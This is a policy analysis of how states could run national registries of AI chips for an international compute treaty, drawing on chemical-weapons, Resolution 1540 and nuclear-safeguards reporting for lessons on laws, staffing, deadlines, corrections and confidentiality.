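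Early figures for on-time declarations can be too high because they leave out states that file later. For activities in 2024, 69 states with something to declare met the deadline of 31 March 2025. Two months later, the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gave the on-time rate as 83 per cent, because only 83 states had filed by then. By March 2026, 90 had filed, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), which lowers the rate to 77 per cent. The rate for 2023 activities was also 77 per cent, with 68 of 88 states on time (OPCW, 2025). For 2025 activities, 66 states met the deadline, and the rate will be 73 per cent if 90 states eventually file again.

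The rate excludes states that should have filed but never did. States with nothing to declare don't have to say so, although 11 did voluntarily for 2024. The others that filed nothing may have had no relevant industry, or they may have failed to complete the form. In 2025 the OPCW had to write to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024.

Of the 14 states that missed the deadline but had filed by the end of May 2025, ten were no more than 30 days late, including Belgium, which was one day late. Kuwait was 364 days late. Uzbekistan sent its 2024 declaration on 5 December 2024, which counts as on time, though its figures for the last 26 days of the year could only have been forecasts.

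### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It forbids states to help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass and enforce laws against such groups. States must also account for related materials, guard them, and control their export and movement across borders. The Council called on every government to report within six months on the steps it had taken or planned to take.

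A committee of the Council's members, assisted by a few experts, enters the answers in a matrix for each state. Each row lists an obligation, and the columns show whether the state has a law and whether it has penalties or other means of enforcement, separately for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The experts add what they find in official public sources, so a state that never reported can still have a partly completed matrix.

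First reports arrived slowly. By July 2008, almost four years after they were due, the committee had received them from 155 governments, about 81 per cent of UN members. It had 176 by 2016 and more than 180 by 2022. Only 102 of the 155 governments had sent further information by 2008. The resolution sets no regular date for updates, so a first report from 2004 might describe an export office that has since closed.

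The matrix does not show whether a control works. A cross in a cell means that the state has taken some step or pointed to a relevant law, and the committee warns in its notes that a cross does not necessarily mean the state has fully met the obligation. A country could receive one for its export-control act even if none of its customs officers could recognise a controlled machine part. The committee treats the matrix as a way to organise information and plan assistance, not as a test of compliance. That is a reasonable use, but an inspector would learn very little from a similar table about whether a country's list of AI chips was complete.

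### Why states fall short

Small and poor countries often have no chemical industry worth declaring, which may be why they have not written laws about it. Comparing the OPCW's list of laws with its list of declarations for 2024 offers some support for this.

| Law reported by July 2025 | States | Declared some activity for 2024 | Declared it on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the whole minimum list | 130 | 77 | 62 |
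| Meets part of it | 36 | 11 | 5 |
| None reported | 27 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 27 states without a reported law, only Kenya and Libya declared anything. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands probably have nothing to declare. But a government that has no power to question companies may also declare nothing because it has never asked them. The table doesn't show whether a country has no plants or has plants its government doesn't know about, and declarations of AI chips would have the same problem.

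States with complete laws were also more likely to report on time: 81 per cent did, compared with 54 per cent of the other two groups combined. The second figure covers only 13 countries, and the laws may not explain the difference, since a well-run government is likely to have both better laws and faster administration.

Governments tend to give lack of staff as the reason. Several told the OPCW that they had too few people, had lost experienced ones, or had nobody able to draft the law. Responses to the OPCW's 2025 questionnaire about national laws also suggest a staff shortage, since only nine of the 27 states without a law answered it, compared with 127 of the other 166. But poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because Burundi, Mali and the Central African Republic have laws that meet the full list, while Iceland does not.

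The OPCW says the difficulty in Iceland, Andorra and San Marino is getting the subject onto the political agenda. It gives the same reason for some poorer states, where parliaments have more urgent business or an election brings in ministers who have never heard of the treaty. Low priority also seems the best explanation for the American delay. It is probably the most common explanation overall, since it fits rich and poor countries alike and few politicians lose votes over a missing chemical declaration.

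Unwillingness is the hardest reason to identify, because a government that doesn't want to comply can claim any of the others. Syria is the clearest case, although it concerns declarations of weapons rather than industry. Bashar al-Assad's government filed a declaration that the OPCW for years considered inaccurate and incomplete. In June 2026 the authorities that replaced it added facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old declaration had omitted, according to the rights group SNHR. The new authorities have told other members that they lack the resources and expertise to do the work alone, and the OPCW (2026) agrees. They therefore need money and specialists from outside, whereas Assad's government would have needed inspectors.

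### Did model laws and legal help work?

The OPCW reviews draft laws, holds workshops and pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones. In the year to July 2025, it commented on legal texts from six states and discussed five new partnerships involving ten states. The United States runs its own programme, with materials on how to set up a national authority and make declarations.

Over a longer period, the number of states with complete laws rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025, while the number with none fell from 47 to 27. At that average pace of about two more complete laws a year, the remaining 63 states would need another 33 years to adopt complete laws.

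It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the help. Governments that ask for advice may be the ones that already intend to act, and the totals do not separate them out. Some of the apparent progress may also be better paperwork. The Philippines and Samoa moved into the complete group in the latest year after the OPCW examined their new submissions. The OPCW credits Samoa's update to closer contact with Pacific states, but Samoa may have either passed a new law or properly described an existing one.

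For most countries that still lack a law, drafting is no longer the main obstacle. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft. Some of these drafts have been stuck for years, and Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and will start again. A model text saves months of drafting, but a minister still has to sponsor the bill and parliament has to make time for it.

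The OPCW has also begun to help states with the politics of passing legislation. Its Influential Visitors Programme brought in four decision-makers from one state and advised them on how to argue for their bill. This addresses the problem more directly than another workshop on definitions would, but the programme is very small, at one country a year, and the OPCW does not report whether the bill passed.

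### What carries over to AI chips

The American delay is the most important warning for an AI agreement. The draft treaty on superintelligence would give states 120 days to find and register their clusters. Even with its chemical weapons act, executive order and rules in place, the United States planned to take 120 days, from 30 December 1999 to 28 April 2000, to collect and file data on the more sensitive sites alone. A state that waited for the AI treaty to take effect before writing its law would almost certainly miss the deadline. Negotiators could require each government to show that its reporting law is in force before it joins.

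Such a condition might be practical because only a few governments are essential. The CWC had to reach 90 states with declarable industry. AI chips are distributed much more unevenly, and most of the leading ones belong to companies that researchers have already identified. If the United States, China and a few other hosts had good laws, a declaration system could cover most of the world's computing capacity before dozens of other countries had passed theirs. Legal advisers could also spend far longer with each of those few governments than the OPCW can with 63.

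The advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. Richardson and colleagues found that more than a hundred countries have data-centre projects, and the draft treaty's low limit would apply to universities and small firms in nearly all of them. Chips are also easier to move than chemical plants, so a harmless country with no AI industry and no reporting law could within a year become a convenient place to put 10,000 smuggled H100s.

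The CWC partly addresses this problem by barring members from exporting the chemicals in its first two schedules to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries' industries a reason to want their governments to join. Chip-exporting states could go further and allow large sales only to countries with a working register. Registers would then get the political priority that chemical laws have lacked, because data-centre developers would press ministers to set them up. The restriction would do nothing about smuggled chips.

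An AI treaty should also require every state to file, even those with no clusters to declare. A one-line statement that officials searched and found nothing takes little effort to write, and a false one is a clear breach. To make the statement more informative than a cross in the 1540 matrix, the form could require officials to report how many operators they wrote to, how many replied, how many sites they visited and how many entries they corrected. A government with a law but no working office would struggle to provide these figures.

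National laws should refer directly to the treaty's list of chips instead of copying it. Changes to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists controlled chemicals, took effect for all members in June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 member states had put the changes into domestic law, in some cases automatically, and another 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not done so or had not told the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention. Chipmakers release new models every year or two, so a country that had to amend an act of parliament for each one would be counting obsolete hardware.

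The chemical timetable would also need to be much faster. American companies have 59 days after the end of the year to report, and officials have another 31, for a total of 90. If new figures were due every 90 days, each quarter's declaration would arrive just as the next quarter ended. Owners of AI chips could report within two weeks, since they only have to count equipment, not reconstruct a year's production. Officials would then have time to question odd figures before sending the declaration abroad.

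## Running the registry office and assembling the declaration

Once a country has a reporting law, an agency has to send out the forms, chase owners who don't reply, visit data halls and get several ministries to agree on the result. That agency could plausibly be an export-control office such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security, an energy statistics agency such as the US Energy Information Administration, a supply-security agency such as the one Finland has chosen, or an AI regulator.

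### Choosing the agency

| Host | Powers | Skills | What companies may fear | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control office | Can demand records, investigate, and refuse export licences | Chip models, trade routes, investigations | An honest mistake could start a criminal case | Ministers may bargain with chip policy in trade talks |
| Energy statistics agency | Can probably require answers, but does not inspect | Surveys and estimates | Little, because it publishes only totals | Its promise of confidentiality clashes with naming sites to a treaty body |
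| Supply-security agency | In Finland, could order a late report but not inspect a site | Infrastructure and emergency planning | Officials may ask for more than chip counts | It depends on the same companies' goodwill in a crisis |
| AI regulator | Whatever its founding law gives it | How developers train and use models | Chip reports could lead to new rules on their models | It may not want to reveal that it overlooked a large cluster |

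The export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has the most useful combination of powers and skills. It already handles American companies' chemical declarations, and its staff know how smugglers move chips. But the register would compete with other urgent work. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the Bureau's head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that his enforcement unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and that its resources were "spread too thin".

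The Bureau of Industry and Security received $235 million for the 2026 budget year (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026), after asking for $303 million and 830 positions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). For 2027 it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). Kessler's enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669.

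More money may not bring back experienced people quickly. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story published in Transport Topics, reports that the Bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, since 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a critical letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Staff losses may not explain all of the delay, since a 43-day government shutdown also interrupted the work.

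The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is smaller, with $135 million and 246 full-time federal staff for 2026, down from 353 staff the year before, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A former head of the agency thought in 2025 that its staff might fall to about 200, according to S&P Global. The EIA wants to spend $8.8 million more on outside support services in 2027 while its salary bill falls by the same amount. Contractors can run a survey well, but chip owners may not want them to see a list of addresses and serial numbers.

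McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, argue that governments should run registers of AI models themselves, with little outsourcing, so that officials build up technical knowledge. They also want the people who monitor AI to work closely with those who write AI policy, which favours having an AI regulator run the register. But a compute register, unlike a model register, involves counting physical chips, and a new regulator would need time to hire inspectors and learn the chip trade.

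For the United States, the Bureau is probably the best host if the register has its own staff and budget line. The law should also protect owners who correct honest mistakes from being prosecuted for them. A country without a large export-control office could start with its supply-security agency and borrow inspectors from the energy regulator. The EIA or its equivalent could still design the form and estimate what is missing.

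Whoever hosts the register should let the other ministries see the records they need. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the Bureau kept information about licence applicants in several systems, and that partner agencies could not easily search some of them. Officials at those agencies said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute process, which would give them the full information. A defence ministry might similarly hold up a declaration because it could not see the evidence behind the figures.

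### How many people it takes

The following illustrative staffing example uses the 1,400 annual filings that the EIA expects from its proposed survey of data centres above 1 megawatt. The hours are assumptions because nobody has published how long officials would take to check a filing. Voltgrid News' figure of 8.7 hours per filing is the time a company would spend on the form.

Suppose checking takes six hours per filing, and each official works about 1,650 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training. The office would need

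1,400 × 6 = 8,400 hours, or about five full-time staff.

If officials also visit 5 per cent of the sites, and each visit takes 80 hours including travel and the written report, they would need

70 × 80 = 5,600 hours, or about three more.

| Design | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| One filing a year, visits to 5% of sites | 14,000 | 8.5 |
| The same, with three short updates a year that take two hours each to check | 22,400 | 13.6 |
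| Four full filings a year | 39,200 | 23.8 |
| One filing a year with 5 million serial numbers, of which 1 in 1,000 fails to match | 15,250 | 9.2 |
| The same, but 1 in 100 fails to match | 26,500 | 16.1 |

The last two rows assume that software compares the serial numbers and an official spends 15 minutes on each mismatch. Recording every chip therefore adds a great deal of work only if there are many mismatches. The office could cut the error rate by making companies upload the manufacturer's delivery file instead of typing the numbers.

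These totals leave out managers, lawyers, programmers and the people who chase missing reports. If those roles double the 8.5 staff in the simplest design, the office needs about 17 people. The Bureau's enforcement unit costs about $408,000 per position, so 17 positions would cost roughly $7 million a year, or 3 per cent of the Bureau's budget. A country that can afford a large AI data centre can afford this office. Finding and keeping 17 suitable people would be harder, since the Bureau lost six times that number in about two years.

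From its first month, the office should record how long each task takes. GAO criticised the Bureau for counting licences and inspections without measuring the hours they required. The Bureau had completed a study in 2016 that included the time per task, but it stopped mentioning the study in its budget requests after 2017. By the time GAO asked about it, the employees who had worked on it had left.

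The work is also seasonal, which annual averages do not show. If all 1,400 filings arrive in mid-January and officials must finish by 7 March, each official has about 280 working hours. The checks alone would then occupy 30 people, and 25 of them would have little to do for the rest of the year.

### What nuclear accountants do

Nuclear accountants avoid much of this rush by reporting changes throughout the year. Countries that have safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must each maintain a state system of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains this requirement and collects best practices for running such a system, from the individual plant up to the government.

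Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state reports each change in a plant's holdings to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The report of a shipment on 3 March is therefore due by 30 April. The plant also stops, usually once a year, to count and measure all its material. The state then sends the IAEA a list of the material and a balance comparing the measured amount with the books. Any difference appears in the balance as "material unaccounted for".

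A chip registry can use the same division between running records and a yearly count. Owners would report purchases, sales and moves as they happened. At the end of each year, the office would send each owner a form prefilled with its current entry, which the owner would confirm or correct. Inspectors could visit at any time of year, because the register would show which chips should be in the data hall that day.

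Suppose 1,100 of the 1,400 forms come back unchanged and take half an hour each, while the other 300 need the full six hours. The January work falls from 8,400 hours to

1,100 × 0.5 + 300 × 6 = 2,350 hours.

Ten people could finish that by 7 March and still make six follow-up visits. But the method relies on owners to report changes during the year. An owner who didn't report a sale in June may also tick "unchanged" in January, so some of the visits should go to owners who never report changes.

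Nuclear accounting has an easier starting point than chip accounting because a country usually has a limited number of licensed nuclear plants, each with staff whose job is to keep the records. Few universities with 200 AI chips employ anyone to keep such records.

### One year, planned backwards

The registry office should plan backward from the treaty deadline. If it plans forward from the end of the year, it may find in March that the ministries have only two days to approve the declaration. The calendar below assumes that states have until 31 March to declare what they held on 31 December, the same 90 days that the chemical treaty allows.

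| Date | Step | Days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Treaty deadline | 0 |
| 28 March | The office submits the declaration | 3 |
| 14 March | Ministries receive the final draft for approval | 17 |
| 7 March | The office stops changing figures | 24 |
| 8 February to 7 March | Inspectors visit sites with serious unexplained differences | 51 to 24 |
| 8 February | Companies' answers to queries are due | 51 |
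| 25 January | The office sends its queries | 65 |
| 15 to 24 January | Officials match the reports with sales, electricity and land records | 75 to 66 |
| 14 January | Owners and operators file | 76 |
| 31 December | Cut-off date for the count | 90 |
| November | The office sends out the forms and fixes the table for converting chip models | 120 or more |

The cut-off must be a single moment for the whole country, such as midnight on 31 December, so that chips moved in December count only once. Each owner should also list any chips in transit at midnight. The law could assign these chips to the sender until the recipient signs for them.

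Officials spend much of their time on queries. If they have questions about 40 per cent of the filings, roughly the share that the EPA queried in its second year of emissions reporting, they must write 560 letters. Each letter should ask about a specific discrepancy, such as why a hall with 2,000 declared H100s uses enough electricity for 5,000, because a request to "review your submission" invites another vague answer. If a quarter of these companies miss the 14-day limit, 140 entries will still be open on 8 February. Three inspectors can visit only about six sites in the following four weeks, so they should go to the largest.

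An unanswered question should not hold up the declaration. The state can submit the company's figure, mark it as disputed and replace it later.

Approval can take longer than the checks. The foreign ministry has to confirm that the form meets the treaty, the defence ministry may have to add its own chips, and the economy ministry may have heard complaints from companies. Bloomberg's sources said that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every export licence and that this slowed the Bureau down. Someone familiar with the Bureau's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog. Any office whose work needs a senior signature risks such delays. The rules should let the head of the registry submit on 28 March unless a minister has objected in writing, and should require ministers to record a reason for changing a company's figure.

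The draft treaty on superintelligence calls for updates every 90 days, which is too little time to complete this calendar. A quarterly version could allow two weeks for filing, two for queries and one for approval, with submission on day 35. Ministers would approve the annual declaration in full and delegate approval of the quarterly updates to the head of the registry. Officials would leave difficult cases open from one quarter to the next, so each disputed entry should show how long it has been disputed.

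### What an entry should show

Each entry should give its source, the date it refers to and a range, so that a foreign inspector can tell whether an official counted the chips or guessed. One of the two sample entries below covers the hall that Alder runs, where Birch owns the chips, and the other covers a group of small clusters nearby.

| | Entry 0147 | Entry 0302 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Birch's chips in Alder's hall | Server rooms too small to report, one province |
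| Quantity | 5,000 H100s | 1,200 H100-equivalents |
| Date of holdings | 31 December | 31 December |
| Source | Birch's list of serial numbers, matched with Alder's report | Importers' sales to small buyers |
| Last official count | 12 November: 4,992 present, one eight-chip server away for repair | None |
| Status | Reported and counted | Estimated |
| Range | 4,992 to 5,000 | 800 to 1,700 |

Nuclear reports carry a code showing whether a plant measured the material itself or relied on somebody else's measurement. For chips, the state should publish separate subtotals for those officials have counted, those owners have reported without a visit, and those officials have estimated. If it published only a total of 6,200, readers could not tell that 5,000 chips had been carefully counted and 1,200 roughly estimated.

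Estimates also need a time limit. Officials may have good reason to estimate small clusters in the first declaration, but repeating the same estimate of 1,200 for five years suggests that nobody has been looking for them. The state could be required to replace each estimate with reported figures within two years or explain why it can't. When it changes its method, it should recalculate the earlier figures, as the EPA did with its greenhouse gas inventory.

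The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has worked on measuring countries' AI computing capacity from outside. Its *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) advises governments to assess their capacity, how effectively people can use it, and its resilience, but only the capacity belongs in a declaration. A later paper, *Measuring Domestic Public Cloud Compute Availability for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses cloud companies' public information about where they offer AI chips.

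This method covers many countries without asking companies for data, but it shows only where customers can rent a type of chip, not how many chips are there. It also misses clusters that companies keep for their own use. A registry could use it as a quick check for missing entries. If a cloud company advertises H100s in a country but has no entry in the register, registry staff should contact the company.

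### Correcting a declaration

Mistakes will be found after the deadline, and the office should never simply overwrite the old figure. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory guide to nuclear reporting formats has separate procedures for corrections, additions and deletions. In IAEA reports, a correction identifies the entry it replaces, so anyone can trace what the state first declared.

Imagine that on 9 May Birch discovers that its December list included 40 servers, with 320 chips, that it had sold to a university on 20 December. The state would send two lines:

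- Correction to entry 0147: 5,000 becomes 4,680. Birch found the error on 9 May.
- Addition of entry 0391: 320 H100s at the university on 31 December. The buyer had not reported them.

The national total stays the same, but inspectors now know where the 320 chips are. If Birch had sold the servers in April, the December entry would have been right and the sale would go into the next update as a change. Without this distinction, a state that lost track of chips could pass off a late discovery as a recent purchase. A deletion would be appropriate if a clerk had entered the same hall twice.

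States should report large errors promptly rather than wait for the next quarterly update. A treaty could require them to report any error above 1,000 H100-equivalents within 14 days of finding it, and smaller errors every quarter. It should also avoid penalising states for the number of corrections they file, since a country may file 60 a year because its inspectors are busy, or none because it has never checked.

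### Small states with a few large sites

Some small countries may have only a handful of large AI data centres, all run by foreign companies. Take a state with three such data centres and 60,000 H100s between them. Checking the three filings takes 18 hours and visiting all three sites takes 240, so the direct work fills less than a sixth of one person's year. Inspectors should visit all three every year, since a 5 per cent sample would be useless when one wrong entry could change the national total by a third.

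The state would still need a reporting law, a secure computer system and someone who can tell an H100 from an older chip. If it employs only one such person, the registry will stop working when that person resigns. The state may also hesitate to confront a company that provides a large share of its tax revenue, so the agency that attracts foreign investors should not run the registry.

The government has the most leverage before construction starts. At that stage, it can write a reporting duty, access for inspectors and a daily fine into the land lease or electricity contract, and require the operator to keep a copy of the serial numbers in the country.

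Several small states could share a registry office. Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency for nuclear accounting since the early 1990s, and each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. A shared chip registry could employ five specialists where each member alone could afford one, and an inspector from a neighbouring country would have less reason than a local inspector to fear the operator. Each government would still have to sign its own declaration and give the visiting inspectors legal power to enter.

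American officials may already be visiting some of these halls. GAO reports that the Bureau carried out 1,509 checks on exported goods and their buyers in 2023, and Kessler wants to raise the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. A host government could ask to join their visits and compare findings afterwards, but it should still count the chips itself.

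## Keeping registry data confidential and passing it abroad

A registry office may have no right to send its declaration abroad. Companies often answer official surveys on the understanding that nobody outside the government will see their answers, and some laws make it a crime for officials to disclose them. A government therefore has to check the terms on which it collected each record before it promises a treaty body a list of sites.

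### Trade secrets, security and state secrets

There can be three reasons to keep a single registry entry confidential. An example is the entry for the 5,000 H100s that Birch owns in Alder's hall and rents to Cedar, the AI developer. Cedar's competitors could use the number to judge how large a model Cedar can train. A saboteur would want the address and a plan of the power supply. If Cedar worked for the defence ministry, the government would have its own reasons to hide the contract.

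Companies usually object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. When Texas legislators complained about unanswered water surveys, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition replied that companies must protect "proprietary, confidential, and competitive information", according to KRGV's *Texas leaders are asking data centers how much water they use*. He suggested that agencies combine the answers and remove the names. But commercial secrets lose value with time, so the government could release older figures. A competitor would gain much less from learning what Cedar had three years ago than from learning what it will install next spring.

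Disclosing details of a compute site can create a security risk that lasts as long as the building. Keeping the address secret does little to protect the largest sites, because satellites can see them. Network diagrams, guard arrangements and the names of people with remote access are more sensitive, and a declaration needs none of them. Every extra recipient adds some risk. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, which would run the proposed Finnish register, made this argument in its *Lausunto* (statement) on another bill, which would have sent the agency's classified information to the State Treasury. It said that giving information to a third party always creates security risks and that only people who absolutely need such material should hold it. If the agency objects to sharing secrets with another Finnish office, it will probably object to sharing them with a foreign one.

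State secrets differ because the government can decide for itself to withhold them. The Finnish Ministry of Defence's *Lausunto* traces the defence exemption in the EU's data-centre reporting rules to Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The ministry adds that data about the server centres of other Finnish security authorities are secret too. An agreement on AI chips would need its own rule for such sites, because a general right to withhold information would let a state leave out its most important clusters.

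### What American law allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 survey of AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act. The Act's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers information that the President considers confidential or that a company has asked the government to protect. Officials may not disclose this information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information* (2015), the Bureau treats every survey answer as confidential, and the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau makes that determination. An official who deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

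Giving a treaty body a list of clusters would count as disclosure even if the body kept it secret. The Under Secretary could still approve the disclosure on the grounds that withholding the list would harm national defence. That would be plausible if the agreement restrained a rival's AI programme and the rival would leave unless it received the American list. But a later Under Secretary could reach the opposite conclusion about the same list, so other governments could not rely on an annual declaration that depends on one official's judgement.

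For a separate reporting programme, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality* forbids the Bureau to "publicly disclose" a company's information without its written permission. On its face, that rule would allow a confidential transfer to inspectors. Similar wording would help in the clause covering the 2024 survey, which bars any disclosure.

Voltgrid News reports that EIA's planned survey of data centres, Form EIA-872, comes under a stricter law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). If an agency promises to use answers only for statistics, the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection* bars it from disclosing them in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. The head of the agency must also approve the disclosure, and no other law may forbid it. A sworn official who deliberately breaks the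 promise can be imprisoned for five years and fined $250,000.

A national total fits within these limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* includes in statistical work the collection of data to describe or estimate something about a whole country or a group within it. If EIA added up the IT power of 1,400 data centres and the State Department reported the total to a treaty body, nobody could use the figure against a particular company.

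A site list has a different purpose, because inspectors would use it to choose which sites to inspect. The U.S. *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* defined non-statistical purposes to include any regulatory or law-enforcement use that affects the rights of an identifiable respondent. An inspection of Alder's hall based on Alder's answer would almost certainly count as non-statistical. Removing Alder's name would not help if the address remained, because under the definition published on GovInfo, data are identifiable when someone can reasonably infer the respondent's identity, directly or indirectly.

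Even a published total can reveal a single company's capacity. Suppose a county has two data centres and EIA reports 40 megawatts for the county. The operator of the 10-megawatt site can subtract its own figure and learn that its competitor has 30. EIA would have to merge the county with its neighbours or leave the figure out. In a country with only three large sites, even the national total could raise this problem.

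Several energy laws give EIA broad powers to share data, but the U.S. Code's *Coordination and oversight of policies* bars it from using them to release identifiable statistical data for non-statistical purposes. The same chapter lets EIA refer false answers to prosecutors if another law penalizes them. That exception would help punish an operator that lied, but it would not let EIA tell a treaty body whether an operator had reported a hall that inspectors later found.

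The Bureau might also struggle to collect the same facts again for the treaty. The Defense Production Act requires the government to make sure, before an inquiry, that no federal agency already has adequate and authoritative data. A company could argue that EIA already has the data, even though CIPSEA stops EIA from handing them over. The Bureau would have a good answer to that objection if its inquiry asked who owned the chips, since EIA has not said that its form will cover ownership.

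EIA can avoid the conflict while its form is still a draft. CIPSEA allows a statistical agency to collect data for other purposes if another law authorises it, the agency keeps those data clearly separate, and it warns the public beforehand. EIA could therefore put the address, number of AI chips and owners on a separate form marked for possible transfer to a treaty body. If the government instead had to repeat the whole survey later to keep its original promise, the 1,400 companies would bear the reporting cost again. EIA estimates that cost at about $1.16 million in total, which is small enough to be worth bearing to keep the promise.

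### Europe's totals and Finland's sharing rules

The European Commission's 2024 regulation allows the Commission to publish data-centre figures only as totals for each member state and for the Union. The regulation treats figures for individual sites as confidential commercial information. The Commission could already give a treaty body the published totals, but it would need a change in the law to send the underlying reports.

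A treaty office could instead collect what data centres publish about themselves under rules such as the Finnish Government's 2024 bill. But the EU directive lets companies leave out business secrets, so the resulting list might be incomplete.

Finland's newer bill allows more sharing inside the country. The supply agency would publish a summary every quarter, the first by 30 September 2027, according to Dawn.fi. Legal 500 says that the summaries would exclude confidential information, but that the agency could, despite the ordinary secrecy rules, give facts about individual sites to designated public bodies and grid operators that need them for their legal duties. An earlier draft, described in Mondaq's *Finland Proposes A New Data Centre Register*, would also have let the agency obtain confidential information from other authorities.

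None of the recipients in these summaries is foreign. Finland's national authority would therefore have no clear right to pass its site list to a treaty body. Parliament could fix this by adding such a body to the recipients in the bill, which is much easier than changing the law after 200 operators have filed.

| Data source | Could a national total go to a treaty body? | Could a site list? |
|---|---|---|
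| Bureau survey under the Defense Production Act | Probably, if it revealed no company's answer | Only after a finding that withholding it harms national defence |
| Form EIA-872 under CIPSEA | Yes, if nobody could identify a respondent | Only with each respondent's consent and EIA's approval |
| European database | Yes, the totals are public | Not under the present regulation |
| Proposed Finnish register | Yes, through the public summaries | The bill would need a foreign recipient |
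| Texas grid audit | Yes, as combined results | Only for projects that agree |

### Asking for permission in Texas

Both CIPSEA and the Texas audit allow disclosure with consent, which seems to offer an easy solution. ERCOT, the grid operator that ran the audit, told developers that it might publish combined results but would keep individual answers confidential, according to Texas Public Radio. In late 2026, it asked them for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and exact coordinates.

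Foxhall (2026) reports in *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* that only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to public disclosure by 3 December. Nearly all of the developers had answered the confidential survey. According to KEDT, ERCOT's Chad Seely thought that concern about exact locations might be part of the reason, so ERCOT replaced the coordinates with the county.

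The result doesn't show that 98 per cent of developers would refuse to let a treaty body see their data. ERCOT asked to publish the answers to everyone, including local opponents, when the governor-elect had promised a moratorium on data centres. It also offered no partial consent, so a developer willing to publish its water use but not its noise levels had to refuse altogether. Refusing had no consequences, because the regulators will not name the projects that refused. The six answered before ERCOT dropped the coordinates, and the count could rise.

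Even so, a government should not base a declaration on voluntary consent. Suppose confidential transfer were 40 times as popular as publication and 60 per cent of companies agreed to it. The declaration would still omit the sites of the other 40 per cent, and owners with something to hide would be among the least likely to consent. Consent can also come from the wrong company. Under CIPSEA, Alder, as the respondent, could agree to release a form describing Birch's chips, although its contract with Birch might forbid it.

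### How existing treaties handle secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention solves the legal problem for both the state sending information and the treaty body receiving it, the OPCW. Its Confidentiality Annex lets a state mark the information it sends as confidential. OPCW staff handle that information under one of three grades of protection and sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW may release general information about how the treaty is working, and it may release information about a particular state with that state's consent.

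In the United States, the 1998 act that implements the treaty exempts companies' confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests, but orders the national authority to provide it to the OPCW and other member states as the treaty requires. American chemical companies therefore know before they fill in a form that their answers may be sent abroad. The Commerce Department's rules automatically treat certain boxes on the form as confidential, so a company doesn't lose protection for them if it forgets to mark them.

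From a chip owner's point of view, the treaty's weakness is that member states routinely receive one another's declarations so that they can judge compliance for themselves. The same practice for AI chips could show Birch's entry to governments whose own companies compete with Birch or Cedar.

Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA may not pass what it learns about a country's nuclear plants to any other state. Within the agency, only staff who need the information may see it, along with the Board of Governors to the extent necessary. The agency can publish summaries if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree. If a plant design is especially sensitive, the state can ask inspectors to read the documents on its premises so that it doesn't have to send copies to Vienna. A chip agreement could treat network diagrams and full lists of serial numbers the same way.

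When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, they published how many missiles and bombers they had at each named base. They exchanged exact coordinates and site diagrams under a separate agreement that kept these from the public, so each government still got everything it needed to plan inspections. ERCOT also made its public locations less precise when it moved from coordinates to counties, but it already had the addresses and was only deciding what to publish, whereas an inspector who knew only the county could not find Alder's hall.

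START I had two main parties, and each shared information about its own armed forces, so the treaty offers little guidance on keeping one company's data from another. The IAEA's rules are a better model for that, provided that rival governments trust the agency's staff to check information the governments cannot see themselves.

### Leaks and their consequences

Registers of sensitive sites attract intruders. In January 2024, hackers broke into an American government system that held security assessments and plans for chemical plants. The cybersecurity agency that ran it found no evidence that they had taken the data, but it could not rule out that they had accessed it, and it warned the companies. Congress had let the legal authority for the chemical security programme lapse six months earlier, so the plants still faced the risk from its files after they had stopped benefiting from it. A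 registry law should therefore state what happens to the data if the agreement ends.

After a 2006 cyberattack that investigators traced to servers in China, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced hundreds of computers and cut its staff off from normal internet access for weeks. Officials reported no evidence that data had been stolen. An office that keeps every cluster's address should store the addresses on a separate network and not rely on ordinary email, which the Bureau's 2024 draft proposed for companies' notifications.

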